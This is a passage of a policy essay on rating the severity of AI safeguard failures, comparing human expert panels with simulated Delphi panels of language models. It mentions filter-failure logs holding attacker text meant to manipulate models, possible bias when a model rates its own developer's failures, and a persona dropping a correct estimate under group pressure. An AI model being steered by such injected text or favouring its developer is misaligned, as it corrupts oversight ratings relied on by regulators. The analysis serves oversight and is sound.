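When experts and superforecasters misjudged AI test scores, they mostly guessed too low. Their errors about real-world effects had no consistent direction. Forecasters underestimated revenue, overestimated public concern, and were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment. They also overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory, though that result comes from a single trial. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that even the people with the best records of forecasting AI capabilities have done worse on politics, economics and culture. None of these scored forecasts concerns the size of the harm from a safeguard failure.

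When a panel rates a failure that has already happened, it does not have to predict what the model can do, because the developer or an outside tester can run it on the relevant tasks. Experts' tendency to underestimate AI progress is therefore a smaller problem for the rating, provided the panel sees recent test results. It is harder to judge what an attacker could achieve with the model's capabilities, and the laboratory trial suggests that experts may overestimate this.

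Suppose a biology filter fails and the share of attackers who can get a model's full help rises by 40 percentage points. The median forecast for the trial implied that full help adds 15 points to a novice's chance of success, so the failure would add 0.4 × 15, or 6 points, on average. The combined trial evidence gives an estimate of about 2 points for full help, so the failure would add only about 0.8 points. If the lower estimate is right, the forecast overstates the effect of the failure by a factor of about 7.5. On a scale where each band covers a tenfold range, that error would usually push the finding up a band.

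Dividing every panel's estimate by seven would be a mistake. At the top of the trial's range, the failure would add about 3.6 points. The trial also tested beginners doing hands-on work, whereas a model can carry out many steps of a cyberattack by itself. Good test scores may therefore translate more directly into real cyberattacks, and experts who expect a large gap between test scores and real attacks could rate a failure too low. A panel should look for a trial with similar attackers and tasks, and show its rating with and without any correction based on that trial.

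The evidence also gives no clear reason to prefer superforecasters to specialists. Superforecasters were more accurate about the laboratory trial but less accurate about AI progress. A panel could include both, with specialists explaining what an attack involves and superforecasters questioning how often people succeed at similar tasks. Asking both groups for a success rate without AI would expose mistakes like the virologists', and the organisers could check some of those answers by watching a few beginners try a harmless version of the task.

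Underestimating AI progress mainly affects how long a severity rating stays valid. LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026 was nearly out of date within three weeks. If a developer rates a failure as low severity because current models add little, but leaves the weakness in place, it could become serious with the next model.

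## Panels made of language models

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, while findings about AI safeguards arrive continually. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine cyberattack scenarios, so it had language models play the experts in eight of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats simulated experts as a possible replacement for human experts or an addition to them.

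Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested such panels in detail in *Scalable Delphi*. They reran SaferAI's ransomware study with language models in place of people in under 11 minutes, for $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. SaferAI's figure of $10,000 and eight weeks also covers building the risk model, but the gap is still very large. Fritz is also a co-author of the SaferAI study.

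### How a simulated panel works

The organisers write a briefing with the question and the evidence. They then give one language model five personas, each describing a different expert. For cyberattacks, these are a specialist in detecting intrusions, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

Each persona separately gives a best estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. A language model acting as mediator summarises the estimates and the main arguments, without attributing them to anyone or recommending a figure. The personas then answer again, and the panel's result is the mean or median of their new estimates. The process needs no human input after the briefing is written.

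### Predicting benchmark scores

Nobody knows the true chance that a ransomware attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on numbers they could look up. Three benchmarks of hacking skill list the success rates of 10 to 23 AI systems. Lorenz and Fritz hid one score at a time, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing one. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the real scores.

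| Benchmark | Correlation (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error from guessing the mean of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The models had not simply memorised the scores, since their average errors were 13 to 19 points when Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench results without giving them any other scores. But the BountyBench correlations overstate how well the panels predict. AI systems fix flaws far more often than they detect them, so a guess based only on the type of task correlates at 0.79 with the real scores. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was about 0.71.

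When the names of the AI systems and the benchmark were hidden, the correlations fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Uninformed guessing produces negative correlations in this test. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so anyone who guesses that average guesses lowest when the true score is highest.

Lorenz and Fritz reasonably take the collapse as a sign that the panels respond to evidence. But nearly all the improvement came from revealing which AI system was which, and describing the benchmark alone barely helped. The test therefore shows mainly that language models can identify which AI systems are stronger. To rate the nine-day filter gap, a panel would need information about what criminals do with an unfiltered answer, which it could not infer from a ranking of AI systems.

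On CyberGym, the panels did worst when the hidden system was better than every system they could see. A developer faces the same situation when its newest model loses a filter.

The personas' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges on the worst benchmark would have to be about 2.5 times as wide to contain the true score 80% of the time. All these tests used a single round of answers, so they provide no evidence that the mediator or the second round improves accuracy.

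### Simulated experts against human ones

SaferAI compared five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the nine people who had assessed its ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. A panel that underestimated the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage by 70% each would underestimate the total by a factor of 37. SaferAI's human experts gave estimates of how much AI increases total damage that were sometimes at least ten times the simulated ones.

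The simulated experts also differed less from one another and gave less weight to very bad outcomes. They sometimes expected an AI that could solve a harder task to help attackers less than one that could solve only an easier task, even though the instructions stated that the stronger AI could do both. One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated values for implausible ones.

In two of the other scenarios, the simulated estimates implied that current AI reduces the expected damage. The personas' stated reason was that AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the shape of the ranges. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use curves with this average:

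average = (lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) / 6

Suppose the baseline is 10 criminal groups, with limits of 1 and 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. The risk then appears to fall by about a quarter, although the most likely value is the same. An overconfident panel could lower a severity rating in this way without giving any reason to think the failure harmless.

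However, simulated experts do not always give lower estimates than human experts. Lorenz and Fritz's panels gave these medians for the same ransomware scenario, assuming the most capable AI. The last column is the product of the first two.

| | Criminal groups | Attempts per group a year | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without useful AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
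| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
| Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 158,000 |

The estimates from Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 differ by a factor of 19, a little over one band on a scale where each band is ten times the one below. The same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, appear about equally often in the two models' written reasons, so a regulator could read both sets and still not know which number to use. Simulated panels also can't be corrected by a fixed factor, because Sonnet 4.5's estimate was below the human experts' and Opus 4.1's was far above it.

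Agreement with human experts is evidence that a model is accurate only to the extent that the experts are. In a rerun of SaferAI's two-hour pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group, group A, by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 17. Nobody had scored either group's accuracy, so this does not show that group A was right. The model and group A may have relied on the same published opinions about AI and hacking.

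Lorenz and Fritz also reproduced a 2019 study of melting ice sheets, whose organisers had scored their experts on seed questions. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. Weighting the experts by performance gave a similar figure to weighting them equally. Of the reproduced studies, this is the one in which agreement between the models and the experts would have been most informative, although experts who score well on seed questions may still be wrong about 2050.

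### Five personas, one model

One question in the ransomware study asked for the average ransom. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those victims pay $550,000. The human experts read the question as intended and estimated the average among victims who pay. On each model, four of the five personas instead started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000.

The fifth Opus 4.1 persona interpreted the question as intended and answered $575,000. The mediator then reported a panel average of $254,000 and noted that one estimate was notably higher. The persona cut its answer to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. Anonymous feedback is supposed to protect a lone expert from this kind of pressure, but here it eliminated the only estimate based on the correct reading. A GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its figure and pointed out that the others were probably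 factoring in the chance of payment.

Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000. A human panel would have had to reconvene. But Opus 4.1's misreading was visible only in its intermediate reasoning, not in the reasons the personas gave the mediator, so a developer that uses such a panel should keep the full record.

Personas add much less variety than five people would. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates from different personas on one model were 2.4 percentage points apart, while those from the same persona on two models were 4.8 points apart. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models to 4.4. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the pilot with five identical superforecasters, the estimates moved by 2 to 3 points.

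If a model underestimates the number of attackers by a factor of five, 500 personas played by that model will probably agree closely on that low figure. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by the disagreement between different models.

### AI against human forecasters

AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in the latest contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. A team of all 274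 systems lost by 12 points, so adding more AI forecasters does not replace the need to choose good ones.

Other contests in 2026 had similar results. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems' accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, which the Institute had already listed as a caveat. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

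The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than prediction markets on a set of heavily traded questions, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the markets alone. This may be the most useful result for a severity panel, because it shows that a model can improve a human estimate even when the model is the less accurate forecaster.

These contests involve events that either happen or don't. A panel rating the nine-day gap has to estimate how much damage the gap added, and nobody will ever observe what would have happened if the filter had worked. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another occurs. Specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that the systems had probably improved but were still worse than top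 superforecasters. The Institute is now testing forecasts of cause and effect with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

AI forecasters can also underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI had solved one by September. A simulated panel might therefore be just as slow as a human one to revise a low severity rating that is out of date.

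### A model that rates its own developer

A developer would probably use its own model for the panel, because that costs least and keeps the logs in-house. None of the tests above asked a model to rate its own developer's safeguard failures. Lorenz and Fritz used a newer GPT model to classify the reasons each panel gave, including the GPT-5.1 panel, and they concede that it may have been slightly biased towards its own model family.

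The developer chooses the model's training data, which may include many documents describing the developer's safeguards as strong. If the same model helped build the filter, it may miss whatever the filter's designers missed. Both problems can arise even if everyone acts in good faith.

The developer's control over the procedure may matter more. A single ambiguity in the ransom question moved GPT-5.1's starting median from $575,000 to $180,000, so a developer could change a rating through the wording alone. The developer could also repeat the exercise until it liked the answer. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of a factor of two, the lowest of 20 runs will typically be too low by a factor of 3.6. Repeating a human panel 20 times would be very expensive, but 20 runs of a simulated one might cost a few hundred dollars. A regulator should insist that the developer fix the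 briefing and the number of runs in advance and hand over every result.

Outsiders could test for favouritism by giving the model the same case file twice, once with its developer's name and once with a competitor's, and comparing the ratings. Removing the names would be less informative if the panel needs the identity of the AI system that failed, as it did in the benchmark tests. A larger experiment would have models from several developers rate the same closed cases from all of those developers, to show whether each model rates its own developer's failures lower than the other models do.

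A regulator could also keep confidential logs away from competitors by running the panel itself, using models that anyone can download. Two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted the benchmark scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. However, the maker of a downloaded model might compete with the developer under review.

The logs of a filter failure may contain text that attackers wrote to manipulate a language model, and that text could also manipulate the models on the panel. Giving the panel counts and summaries checked by a person is safer than giving it raw requests.

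### Sorting findings and challenging human panels

Simulated panels are easier to justify for deciding which findings people should look at first than for assigning severity bands, because sorting needs only a roughly correct order, not an accurate estimate of each finding's severity. Suppose a developer has 200 findings a year, of which 10 are serious, and the simulated panel passes 40 to human experts, including 8 of the serious ones. The experts' workload falls by four-fifths, but two serious findings remain among the other 160. If the experts also check 16 of those at random, they have only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of the two.

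The threshold for passing a finding on to people should therefore be low. One sensible rule would be to pass on any finding that at least one of several different models gives a 5% or greater chance of being high or critical. Averaging across models could hide the disagreement that calls for a closer look.

Because a panel of language models is inexpensive to rerun, it can also help with ratings that go out of date. When a new model comes out, the developer could rerun the panel on every open finding and send people the findings whose estimates have risen. Lorenz and Fritz did something similar with the ice-sheet study when they added recent observations to the briefing, which lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. They do not claim that this is the right amount.

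A simulated panel can also improve a human one. Before the experts meet, the organisers can put the draft questions to the simulated panel, and a split like the one over ransoms would show that the wording needs work. Once the experts have given their first private answers, the facilitator can introduce arguments from the simulated panel that none of the experts has raised. Introducing them earlier would risk anchoring the experts on the model's figures.

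The final report should keep the human experts' estimates separate from the models'. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes expert forecasts of political events beside those of three AI forecasting companies, with the companies' reasoning. If the experts gave a failure a 2% chance of being critical and the models gave it 20%, a regulator could ask the experts to respond to the models' arguments before accepting the lower figure.

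Organisers could also score models more thoroughly than they score people, because a model can answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon, while a human expert might answer 15. That would be enough to measure how much the model's ranges need to widen. The answers would have to be newer than the model's training data and impossible for it to look up, and each new version of the model would need a fresh test. Questions about the damage from real safeguard failures would remain as scarce as they are for human panels.
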